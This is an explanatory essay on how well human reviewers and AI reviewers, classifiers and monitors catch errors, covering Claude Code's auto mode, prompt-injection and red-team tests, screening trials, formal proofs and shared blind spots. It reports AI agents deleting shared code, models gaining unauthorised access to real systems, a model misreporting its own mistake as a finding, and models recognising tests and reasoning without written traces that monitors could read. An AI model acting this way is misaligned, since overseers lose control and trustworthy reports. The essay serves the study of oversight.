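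Bainbridge made the core of this argument about industrial operators in 1983. Mitchell and colleagues add a feedback loop specific to AI. Companies often use people's approvals to train and evaluate their systems. If tired reviewers approve whatever sounds fluent and confident, training will reward fluent, confident explanations, which make it even easier to approve the next output without reading it.

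Their paper is a position paper with no new experiments. It draws on research into older forms of automation, users' own reports of declining attention, and early measurements of brain activity in people who write essays with AI. This evidence is suggestive, but it doesn't establish how quickly a loan officer or a doctor would lose the ability to catch errors.

Research on breast screening suggests why such a loss would be hard to notice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build up trust. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong. The radiologists rated the following shares of mammograms correctly:

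| Radiologists' experience | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

In a study by Dratsch and colleagues, the least and most experienced radiologists differed in accuracy by less than three percentage points when the AI's suggestions were right, but by almost 26 points when they were wrong. A hospital whose radiologists were slowly losing their skill might therefore see little change in its results until the AI made a mistake. However, the study compared different radiologists at one time and did not follow any whose skill was fading. The researchers also made the suggestions wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate.

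In the heart-sound trial, the doctors' confidence fell over the 40 recordings, but their unaided accuracy did not. That is much too short a time to forget how to listen to a heart, but losing confidence could have a similar effect if it makes people give up correct answers. Skill does not fully protect a reviewer either. The Transmitter describes a study of 50 professional mammogram readers in which the six most skilled caught fewer of the difficult cancers when they used a computer aid.

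Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers regularly do the underlying task without AI, or alternate between assisted and unassisted work. If each of the lender's employees decided ten applications a week without seeing a recommendation, it would take each of them two and a half hours, at 15 minutes per application. The lender could also use these decisions to check how good their unaided judgement still was.

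One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions, and following a plan as it unfolds is much more demanding than evaluating results. This reply is good for agents but weaker for the lender's classifier, which gives one answer per applicant that somebody can check before it is used.

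### When human review works

People do catch mistakes. In the heart-sound trial, the AI misclassified all of the last ten recordings, and the doctors corrected 58% of its errors even though they mostly hadn't noticed that it was failing. The Parliament Magazine gives other examples, including child welfare staff who corrected wrong algorithmic advice and drivers who took over when their self-driving car was heading for danger. Review also doesn't always decline as volume grows. In the public software projects described earlier, developers reviewed a growing share of AI agents' work even as the agents produced more of it.

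Expertise seems to help when there is an error to find. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma et al., 2026), 20 professionals used the same AI agent on a data-science test that a large American company gives to job applicants. Participants who delegated more to the agent finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and scrutinised the agent's output, but they finished less. Having to think aloud while working may have made all the participants more careful than usual.

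In Anthropic's study, by contrast, IT之家 reports that neither research experience nor self-rated expertise reliably protected the analysts from the agent's influence. The two findings are compatible because an invalid solution conflicts with something an expert knows, whereas the analysts were choosing between two sound methods and could not have learned from the data that they were following a coin flip.

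The lender's employees are therefore much more likely to catch an error that is visible on the screen. If the screen shows the figure 5,200 next to a payslip for 52,000, an employee can spot the mistake in a few seconds and correct it if permitted to act. But if the system has given too little weight to a self-employed applicant's good years, the screen shows no such mismatch. To find that error, the employee would have to assess the application from scratch, which is the work the lender bought the system to avoid.

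## How AI reviewers work and what they catch

An AI reviewer could open all 2,000 payslips every day, because it doesn't get tired or run short of time. Whether it would catch the misread salary depends on what its designers let it read and tell it to look for.

Automated oversight can use AI or other software, and it takes four main forms. A blocking classifier decides, before an agent acts, whether the action may go ahead. At the lender, it could stop an agent from emailing an applicant's payslip to an outside address. A grader scores finished work, for example by comparing each recommendation with the documents in the file. A monitor reads the record of what a system has already done. It can't prevent those actions, but it could raise an alarm if refusals of self-employed applicants doubled after a software update. A proof checker tests whether a mathematical proof about a program is valid.

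Anthropic relies heavily on AI to review the code of Claude Code, its coding agent, because Claude now writes about 90% of that code. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) describes a proposed change that went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, and a reviewer that spent most of its effort on code that predated the change. A reviewer can nearly always find something else to comment on, so somebody has to define what it should examine and when the work is good enough.

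### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Claude Code edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. It originally asked the user before most of these actions, and *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users accepted 93% of the requests. Users who tired of the requests could switch off all the checks. In March 2026 Anthropic offered them auto mode, in which a separate AI model approves or blocks actions in the user's place, so the user moves from approving actions (in the loop) to monitoring them (on the loop).

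Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* sets out a fixed order for deciding on each action:

1. Rules written by the user or their organisation come first. A rule can allow an action, forbid it, or require Claude Code to ask a person.
2. If no rule applies, the agent may read files and edit those in its project folder, with a few exceptions. Developers can inspect and undo such edits later.
3. Almost everything else, such as running a command or sending data over the internet, goes to the classifier.
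4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives a refusal and looks for another way to do the task.

The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the commands the agent has run or wants to run. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations and the contents of any files and web pages the agent has read. Anthropic's engineers chose this so that the agent couldn't talk the classifier into a bad decision and hostile text on a web page couldn't reach it. When they included the extra material, the classifier got worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. When they gave it only the commands, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

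Withholding information from the classifier prevents it from catching some errors. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found the ID in a list or made it up. A reviewer with the same design would also miss the misread salary in the lender's case, because it would never receive the payslip.

The classifier mostly has to decide whether an action is dangerous and, if so, whether the user authorised it. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", which are parallel versions of a program's code. The agent listed the branches on the shared server and tried to delete a batch of them. Auto mode would block this because nobody could undo the deletion and the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Only a specific request counts as permission.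 According to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, asking the agent to "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise it to overwrite the code's shared history, but asking it to overwrite that history does.

By default, the classifier blocks the agent from mass-deleting cloud storage, changing live systems or running code downloaded from the internet, among many other actions. Several of its rules protect other checks by preventing the agent from approving its own code changes, merging a change that no human has approved, or disabling a test that guards the program's security.

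The classifier is not allowed to approve sending a company's code or passwords to an outside destination, even if the user asks. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Organisations can add their own absolute prohibitions and require a person to approve particular actions. These safeguards are more reliable than an instruction given in conversation. If a user writes "don't push until I review", the classifier will block the push, but the instruction can be lost when Claude Code condenses a long conversation to save space.

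After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code prompts the user to decide. If the user approves the action, auto mode resumes. If no user is present, the blocked action doesn't happen and the agent continues working.

This hand-back happens only when the classifier blocks actions, so the user isn't brought back if it wrongly allows a dangerous one. Anthropic says that repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the company's systems, so the user will often be sorting out false alarms.

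### People and the classifier on the same commands

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic began making auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers, and it has since made auto mode the starting mode for interactive terminal sessions in general. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) presents the evidence for the change.

For the main experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it in 143 sessions (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

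Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers rejected six that the classifier allowed. The remaining figures follow from these:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers' miss rate was therefore 86.4%, compared with 11% for the classifier. Using both would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone, so people who review like these testers add almost nothing as a second check. The testers also rejected fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

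The testers were not working on their own projects, and a mistake would not have deleted a real database. Developers with something to lose would probably check more carefully, but the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual. The gap is large enough to remain despite much of this uncertainty. Even if real developers caught four times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still catch only 54%.

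The choice of commands matters more. Anthropic sells the product, and clearly dangerous commands are the easiest to write a rule for. Anthropic's March account, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports a test of an earlier version on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted. The classifier missed about nine of them (17%). With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

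In most of the misses the engineers examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, it might take "clean up the PR", a request to tidy a proposed code change, as consent to overwrite shared history. The classifier is also a Claude model, so it may miss some of the same problems as the agent.

### False alarms

Anthropic's August announcement gives no false alarm rate for either the testers or the classifier. The March account gives one for the classifier and shows the trade-off involved in keeping it low.

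The classifier works in two steps. A fast filter answers yes or no and errs on the side of blocking. A slower check then reasons about whatever the filter flagged and lets some of it through. Across 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, the filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of sound actions, and the slower check reduced this to 0.4%. But the slower check raised the miss rate on the 52 real cases from 6.6% to 17%, because it let through some dangerous actions that the filter had flagged.

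Because dangerous actions are rare, most blocks may still be mistaken, as most objections were in the lender example. Suppose ten of 10,000 actions are dangerous. With a miss rate of 17%, the classifier would stop about eight of them and about 40 safe actions, so five blocks in six would be mistakes. Claude Code can tolerate this because a mistaken block, unlike a wrongly reversed loan decision, usually only means the agent has to try again.

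### What users do in real sessions

Users now approve 97% of permission requests in Claude Code but reject 39% of the plans it presents before starting a task. As with the lender's staff, the high approval rate alone doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. The difference between the two rates is more informative. Users see plans less often than commands, and reviewing a plan means judging whether it fits what they want, which they know better than anyone. Still, users may reject a plan only because they have changed their minds or prefer another approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how many errors they catch.

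Users started a quarter of interactive sessions with the permission checks switched off. Without an AI reviewer, these users' sessions would realistically get no review.

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026, on accounts whose owners had agreed to let it use their data. It included only sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and had an AI model grade each one on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. In 6.3% of the manual approval sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions, there was a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database.

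This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The flagged sessions were also not a random sample, and the percentage of them that were harmful depends partly on how many harmless sessions were flagged. For example, each mode could have 10,000 sessions, with 24 harmful ones that were all flagged. If the safety systems flagged 380 manual sessions and 1,000 auto mode sessions in total, 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions would be harmful, even though auto mode had prevented nothing. Anthropic doesn't report how often each kind of session was harmful overall. The AI grader may also have made mistakes.

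### Deliberate attacks

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic strengthened the classifier against the attacks that Apollo shared, and Apollo then tested the new version on attacks it had withheld. On these, the new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught. Over both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The attacks were more malicious than anything the agent would normally attempt, so neither figure is the miss rate in ordinary use.

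Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file to take control of an agent. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode. This is only weak evidence that the AI reviewer helps, because just 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode.

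The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol show more about what an AI reviewer can add. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time when the model ran with full access and 5.83% when OpenAI's automatic reviewer checked its actions, so the reviewer prevented about two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. OpenAI released a newer version of that reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the comparison.

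Each of these tests compares an AI reviewer with ordinary users, an earlier version of itself, or no reviewer. None compares it with an expert who has time to examine each action. Anthropic says that auto mode does not replace careful human review of high-stakes systems, and recommends that people check major changes to live systems themselves.

### Mammograms and the second radiologist

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, report a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to this procedure or to screening with AI support. The trial is a large, careful test of how to divide checking between software and people, though it wasn't automated oversight in the strict sense because the AI looked for cancer rather than for another system's mistakes.

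The software gave each mammogram in the AI group a risk score. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, one radiologist read those with a low or intermediate score, and two read those with a high score. Lund University reports that the software also marked suspicious areas in the image. At least one radiologist therefore read every mammogram, and the radiologists still decided what it showed.

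With AI support, screening found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for the standard procedure. Doctors diagnosed the remaining cancers between screenings or within two years of the last one. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer got a negative result, so the higher detection rate did not bring more false alarms. The radiologists also had fewer images to read.

The trial's main aim was to establish that AI support didn't lead to many more cancers appearing between screenings. Gommers and colleagues decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%. Doctors found 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other. Allowing for chance, the true difference could lie between a 35% reduction and an 18% increase. AI support passed the test because even an 18% increase is below the 20% limit, but the trial doesn't establish that it prevents these later cancers.

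Most of the improvement in the detection rate came from finding more cancers at screening. The published rates imply about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it. Some of the extra cancers might otherwise have appeared after the two years of follow-up, or never have caused trouble.

Because the software both chose the number of readers and marked suspicious areas, the trial can't separate the effects of the two. It also measured average results with a system that worked well. In the earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists did much worse when the AI's suggestion was wrong, but both findings can be true of the same hospital.

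An AI system that reads breast cancer screening scans alone can miss fewer cancers than a human reader but raise more false alarms. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, which covers 115,973 cases, an AI system detected 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.54 for the first human reader. It also recalled 6.5% of women for further tests, compared with 5.5% for the human reader. That is between five and six additional recalls for each additional cancer detected.

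A more cautious arrangement lets the AI add cases for review but never remove them. Dembrower and colleagues had radiologists read mammograms without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was above a set level, the case went to a meeting of radiologists even if no radiologist had flagged it. This triple reading outperformed the conventional procedure, but it doesn't reduce the amount of initial reading radiologists have to do.

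The lender could copy the Swedish trial by having one employee read each ordinary file and two read each file that an AI reviewer flags as doubtful. The Swedish programme saved time only on the second reading, so the lender would still need 21 employees to read every file carefully once, which is the expense it hoped to avoid.

### Proofs that software can check

Software can check some work completely. A proof checker is a small program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that it doesn't matter if an AI writes nonsense, because the checker will reject an invalid proof and make the AI try again. Anyone relying on the result needs to trust the checker, but not the AI that wrote the proof.

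Fermat's Last Theorem shows how much reviewing work a computer-checkable proof can save. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof was 129 pages long, and mathematicians needed months to verify it. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* announced a computer-checkable proof of 13 million lines, which Claude had written in 11 days. Nobody has to read those lines, but a person still has to confirm that they prove the right statement, namely that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when *n* is a whole number greater than 2.

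The same method works for computer programs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) described a project with Theorem, a company that specialises in such proofs. Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that many other programs reuse, and found bugs that had escaped notice for years. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by feeding it many generated inputs (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). A proof can cover every input up to a stated limit, including those that such tests never try.

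According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), these proofs cover 239 test programs and inputs smaller than 64 megabytes, in a mathematical model of one type of processor and operating system. Within those limits, the programs finish normally without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The proofs don't establish that a program gives the right answer, so one that read a salary of 52,000 as 5,200 could still satisfy the same guarantee.

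Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove and how to model the program's environment. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about formal verification but notes that verified systems can still have bugs and that people mean many different things when they call software "formally verified".

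Suppose the lender replaced its AI with a program that applied written criteria, and proved that the program never refuses anyone whose recorded income and debts meet those criteria. The applicant with the misread salary would still be refused, and the proof would still be valid, because it covers only the recorded income, which is 5,200. An AI system could help write a better requirement, but somebody would have to notice that the existing one doesn't require the record to be accurate.

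### Clear standards and sufficient evidence

The more precisely people can say what counts as correct, the more of the checking they can automate. Once they have settled what a proof must establish, software can do all the rest of the checking. In auto mode, a ban on sending passwords to outsiders leaves little to interpret, but the classifier struggles to decide whether a vague request amounts to permission. Only the user can say which plan they prefer.

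Even with a clear standard, a reviewer needs the evidence to apply it. A woman either has breast cancer or doesn't, but a mammogram may not show which, so both radiologists and AI miss cases. Whether a recorded salary matches a payslip is about as clear as any question in lending. A grader given both documents could compare them in all 2,000 files, although it might sometimes misread a poor scan. A classifier without the payslips couldn't make the comparison.

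There is no such standard for how much weight to give a self-employed applicant's bad year. The lender could create one by telling its AI reviewer to average the last three years' income in every file. But a rule that is easy to check may be worse than a loan officer's judgement, for instance if it penalises someone whose business has fully recovered. Someone also still has to decide whether to average three years or two, and that choice will determine whether some applicants get a loan.

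## Whether an AI reviewer is an independent check

A lender that adds an AI reviewer may still want a person to check the files afterwards for errors the AI missed. How much the person adds depends on whether the two checks are independent. The second check is independent if it is no more likely to miss errors the first missed than errors the first caught.

Suppose the AI reviewer misses 10% of the lender's 40 daily errors, or four, and a person who then reads every file misses 20% of errors. If their misses are independent, the person misses 20% of those four, and 0.8 errors a day get through. If the person instead reads only the AI reviewer's summary of each file, the summaries will describe the files with missed errors as sound. The person might then miss 80% of the four, letting through 3.2 errors a day, four times as many.

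The lender could not learn this from the two miss rates alone. A person who misses 3.2 of those four errors and 4.8 of the other 36 still misses eight of the 40, or 20%. The lender would have to count the errors that both checkers missed, and it can only count those it discovers some other way.

### Why checkers miss the same errors

Two checkers can make correlated errors, meaning mistakes on the same cases, without seeing each other's work, because some files are harder than others. Suppose ten of the 40 errors involve badly scanned payslips. The AI reviewer misses four of these ten and nothing else. The person misses five of the ten, and three of the 30 errors on clear scans. Their miss rates are still 10% and 20%, but all four of the AI reviewer's misses are on bad scans, where the person misses half the errors, so two errors a day get through instead of 0.8.

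In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands in Claude Code, testers were somewhat more likely to approve the commands that auto mode's classifier also missed. They approved 95% of the commands it allowed and 85% of those it blocked, presumably because some commands looked harmless to both.

The AI reviewer also needs to be independent of the system it checks. A supplier might advertise a miss rate of 5%, measured on errors from many sources, but the lender needs to know the miss rate on its own system's errors. If the reviewer and the system run on the same model, the reviewer may misread the same scans and miss 40% of those errors, or 16 a day. A reviewer that runs on a different model and misses 15% of errors from any source would miss six a day.

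Better evidence can matter more than a different reviewer. An AI reviewer that rereads the blurred payslip may read the salary as 5,200 again. One that compares the salary with the applicant's bank statements has a separate chance of finding the mistake, even if it runs on the same model.

### How similar models' mistakes are

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) measures how far AI models make the same mistakes. Counting how often two models agree would be misleading, because two accurate models agree most of the time just by being right. The paper therefore compares their agreement with what their accuracy alone would produce:

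similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

A score of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and a score of 1 means they always agree.

In the lender example, the two checkers are right on 90% and 80% of the 40 wrong recommendations. If they were independent, both would be right 72% of the time (90% × 80%) and both would be wrong 2% of the time (10% × 20%), so their expected agreement is 74%. When the person reads only the summary, both are right 78% of the time and both are wrong 8% of the time, so they agree 86% of the time. Their similarity is (0.86 − 0.74) ÷ (1 − 0.74), or about 0.46. The paper's version, CAPA, also handles questions with more than two possible answers and uses the probability that each model gives to each answer.

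The researchers then had AI judges grade other models' answers. One judge, a Google model called Gemma 2, graded 38 models on about 8,700 questions each. Even after adjusting for the models' accuracy, the researchers found that the judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. More capable models also tended to make more similar mistakes, which is a reason to doubt that better AI reviewers will be more independent.

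*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) supports the same conclusion. In one large set of test results, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, models that chose at random among the three wrong ones would match only a third of the time. Large, accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies built them.

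Both studies tested models that are now well out of date. Today's models make fewer mistakes, but the proportion that different models share may not have fallen. In Anthropic's newer study of analysts, the agent without instructions nearly always chose the same methods, so a second copy of it would usually have endorsed what the first had done.

Shared mistakes limit what a lender can gain by adding more AI reviewers. Suppose each reviewer misses four of the 40 errors. In one case, the reviewers' misses are all independent. In the other, no model can detect two of the errors, and the reviewers' misses among the other 38 are independent.

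| AI reviewers | Errors missed by all, if independent | Errors missed by all, if two are invisible to every model |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 2.0 |

A third reviewer catches nine tenths of the errors that the first two miss if the reviewers are independent, but almost none if they share a blind spot. The lender pays for the third reviewer in either case, and the three approvals in its records look equally reassuring.

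### Models that prefer their own work

An AI reviewer may also be more lenient towards work that it did itself or would have done the same way, which researchers call self-preference. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, found an example when it tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, but the models still preferred their own output to better work by people.

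Epoch's earlier round of tests shows how a mistake can survive when the system that made it also interprets the results. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit on text length too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) says that GPT-6 Astra then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. An AI reviewer that read only the write-up would see a clear result supported by data. To catch the mistake, it would have to check the records of the failed runs and find out why they returned no answer.

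Epoch's tasks included designing charts and planning research, where quality is partly a matter of judgement. Self-preference should matter less when a reviewer only compares two salary figures. At the lender, it would matter more for a self-employed applicant with irregular income. If the screening system gives a bad year too much weight, a reviewer built on the same model is likely to accept that weighting.

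### The regress argument

If AI reviewers can share the faults of the systems they check, somebody has to find out whether a particular reviewer works. This leads to a general argument against relying on AI reviewers alone:

1. Nobody should rely on a reviewer until something has shown that it works.
2. If the only thing that has shown this is another AI reviewer, then something must first show that the other reviewer works.
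3. Adding AI reviewers therefore lengthens the chain without ever completing it.
4. So either the chain ends in a person, or nothing vouches for it.

The first claim is reasonable, but it requires only occasional testing, much as a thermometer needs calibrating from time to time rather than checking at every reading. The lender could test its AI reviewer on a few hundred files and then rely on it for thousands, as long as neither the reviewer nor the applications change much.

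The argument fails at the last claim, because people's reliability has to be established too. The testers who approved 86% of the dangerous commands would have been poor final reviewers. And if comparing a person's decisions with the facts can establish their reliability, it can do the same for an AI reviewer. The regress ends with evidence that doesn't depend on any reviewer in the chain, such as an employer's confirmation of the applicant's salary.

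Lenders get some evidence of this kind by seeing whether borrowers repay, but only for the loans they grant. If the lender wrongly refuses an applicant, it never learns that the applicant would have repaid. Half of its 40 errors may therefore go unnoticed unless somebody looks for them.

So the argument shows that somebody must arrange for evidence from outside the chain, but it doesn't prove that a person must check the AI reviewer's decisions.

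### Sampling and known cases

The simplest way to get such evidence is to have people re-examine a random sample of the files that the AI reviewer passed. Suppose the reviewer misses 10% of errors and wrongly objects to 5% of sound files. It would pass 1,866 files a day, four of which contain an error. Two employees, reading 192 of these a day between them at five minutes each, would read a file with an error about every two and a half days. If they miss 20% of errors, they would notice one about every three days.

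That is enough to detect a large rise in the AI reviewer's miss rate. If a software update raised the rate to 50%, the two employees would find between one and two errors a day, and the lender would notice within about a week. But if the rate rose from 10% to 15%, they would find an error every two days instead of every three, and it could take about three months to tell this apart from chance. The employees must also read each file before they see the AI reviewer's verdict, or the sample will have the same weakness as the summaries.

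Another method is to test the reviewer on cases where people already know the answer. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, did this with a monitor that looks for AI models cheating in its tests. AISI ran the monitor on examples of cheating that people had found by hand to estimate its miss rate. It still published its counts of cheating as lower bounds, because the monitor might have missed some cases.

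This caution is justified because the examples include only cheating that people were able to find. If the same features make cheating hard for both people and the monitor to spot, the estimated miss rate will be too low.

Anthropic's investigation of four security incidents in 2026 shows that known cases are useful, but that a few of them prove little. During tests of their hacking abilities, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The tests were supposed to be simulations, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company first had AI agents search for affected records. The search covered about 141,000 records and found three incidents, but it missed a set of records that contained the fourth. Anthropic discovered those records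 only while assembling material for METR, an outside evaluation group.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found all four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is encouraging, but a search that missed half of all such incidents would still find all four about once in 16 attempts. Claude was also reviewing records of its own behaviour, and could not examine the 98% of records that the first scan had set aside. The discovery of the fourth incident may be more convincing, since an outsider's request led people to look at records that the AI search had not covered.

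### Other models and formal proof

The lender could also buy its AI reviewer from a different company than its screening system, which should remove shared mistakes that come from one company's training or software. But Kim, Garg and colleagues found correlated errors across companies too, so using a different company is weak evidence of independence. The lender would do better to test several reviewers on its screening system's known mistakes and choose the one that misses the fewest, whoever built it.

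A formal proof is a much stronger answer to the regress, because for the property proved, the chain of checks ends with the proof checker. This holds only for claims about the program, so the lender would still need outside evidence of what an applicant earns.

### Weaker judges of stronger systems

Sampling works only if the person checking can tell a right answer from a wrong one. When an AI system knows more than its checker, or works with far more material than anyone can read, the checker needs help. Research on this problem is called scalable oversight. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, 2026) describes its question as whether oversight could be made robust enough to train superhuman systems.

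One method is debate, which Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). They used questions about long stories, and each question had two possible answers. Two copies of a strong model read the story and argued for opposite answers. A judge who had not read the story then chose an answer. The debaters could quote from the story, and software marked which quotations were genuine.

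Human judges chose correctly 88% of the time with a debate and 60% without one. Weaker AI models acting as judges chose correctly 76% of the time with a debate and 48% without. The debates helped even though each system argued for an assigned side regardless of whether it was true.

At the lender, one AI system could argue for approving an application and another for refusing it. An argument for approval would probably quote the 52,000 on the payslip, and an employee could check that quotation in seconds. But a judge who is right 88% of the time would be wrong about 240 of the lender's 2,000 files, six times as many as the screening system gets wrong. Debate would therefore make sense only for files that are already in doubt. (The story questions were also harder than a typical loan file, so the employee might do better than 88%.)

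Debate has a further weakness when both sides come from the same model. If both copies misread the scan as 5,200, neither will quote the right figure, so the judge won't see it. In later experiments by Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, reported in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. On other kinds of question, debate did not consistently improve on having the judge answer directly.

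A weaker model can also supervise a stronger one by labelling the examples that the stronger one learns from. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* found that the stronger model improved more when the two made different mistakes. Independence seems to help here too, and it will be harder to find if capable models keep becoming more similar.

### How far AI developers rely on AI monitors

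AI developers already depend on automated oversight of their own agents. Typically, one advanced AI agent monitors another by reviewing its actions and written reasoning, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes an internal system in which an AI monitor examined roughly half of the text that the company's agents processed. A second stage filtered out false alarms and passed about 50 records a week to human researchers. Anthropic has since extended the monitoring to most other internal uses of its advanced agents, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

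The researchers who read those 50 records are in the same position as a loan officer who sees only the files the AI reviewer picks out. They can correct its false alarms but never see the records it wrongly passes.

For AISI's May 2026 report *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, government, charities and universities, and reviewed the research. They concluded that current oversight depends on features of today's AI systems that are likely to erode unless somebody intervenes. AISI's summary of the report, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, says that existing techniques largely work well for now, but lists more than twenty ways they could get worse. Some of the loss could go unnoticed because developers don't routinely track many of the features that matter.

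One of those features is that models write out their reasoning in ordinary language, which Taylor calls the most informative signal monitors have. A monitor that can read an agent's plan may recognise a harmful purpose behind actions that look innocent one at a time. But the agent being checked writes that text, so the monitor partly depends on the agent's account of its work, much as the loan officer depends on the AI reviewer's summary. A monitor that looks only at actions avoids this dependence but has less information.

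By December the written record had become less complete. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". According to the Chinese news site ifeng, the paper's tests found that GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing down any working, mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. As models become able to do more without writing, a monitor learns less from what they write. AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly where misbehaviour is hard to hide or would take long reasoning to carry out.

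### Models that suspect a test

Developers judge a model partly by how it behaves in tests, and those results are less reliable if the model behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested. AISI said in its May summary that advanced models are increasingly able to recognise tests and adjust their behaviour. ifeng reports that in one AISI test before the release of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated.

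The 96% figure does not show that the model acts on the possibility that it is being tested, or that it can tell tests from real work. Judging the test results also requires knowing how often the model considers this possibility in real use. If it did so in 96% of real tasks too, its behaviour in tests might be a fair guide to its behaviour elsewhere, because considering the possibility would be equally common in both. If it did so in only 10% of real tasks, the tests would be measuring its behaviour under conditions that seldom occur in use.

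Experts also disagree about how much the tests can prove. Some of the strongest evidence comes from controlled scenarios that give a model an opportunity to misbehave, but AISI's interviewees were divided on whether these scenarios are meaningful. If a model recognises the scenarios as tests, all of them can give the same wrong answer, so adding more has the same problem as adding AI reviewers that share a blind spot.

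### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In its August report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against their developers' intentions was low. The report includes Claude's review of this assessment. The review may help find gaps in the argument, but it is hardly an independent opinion on whether Claude is safe.

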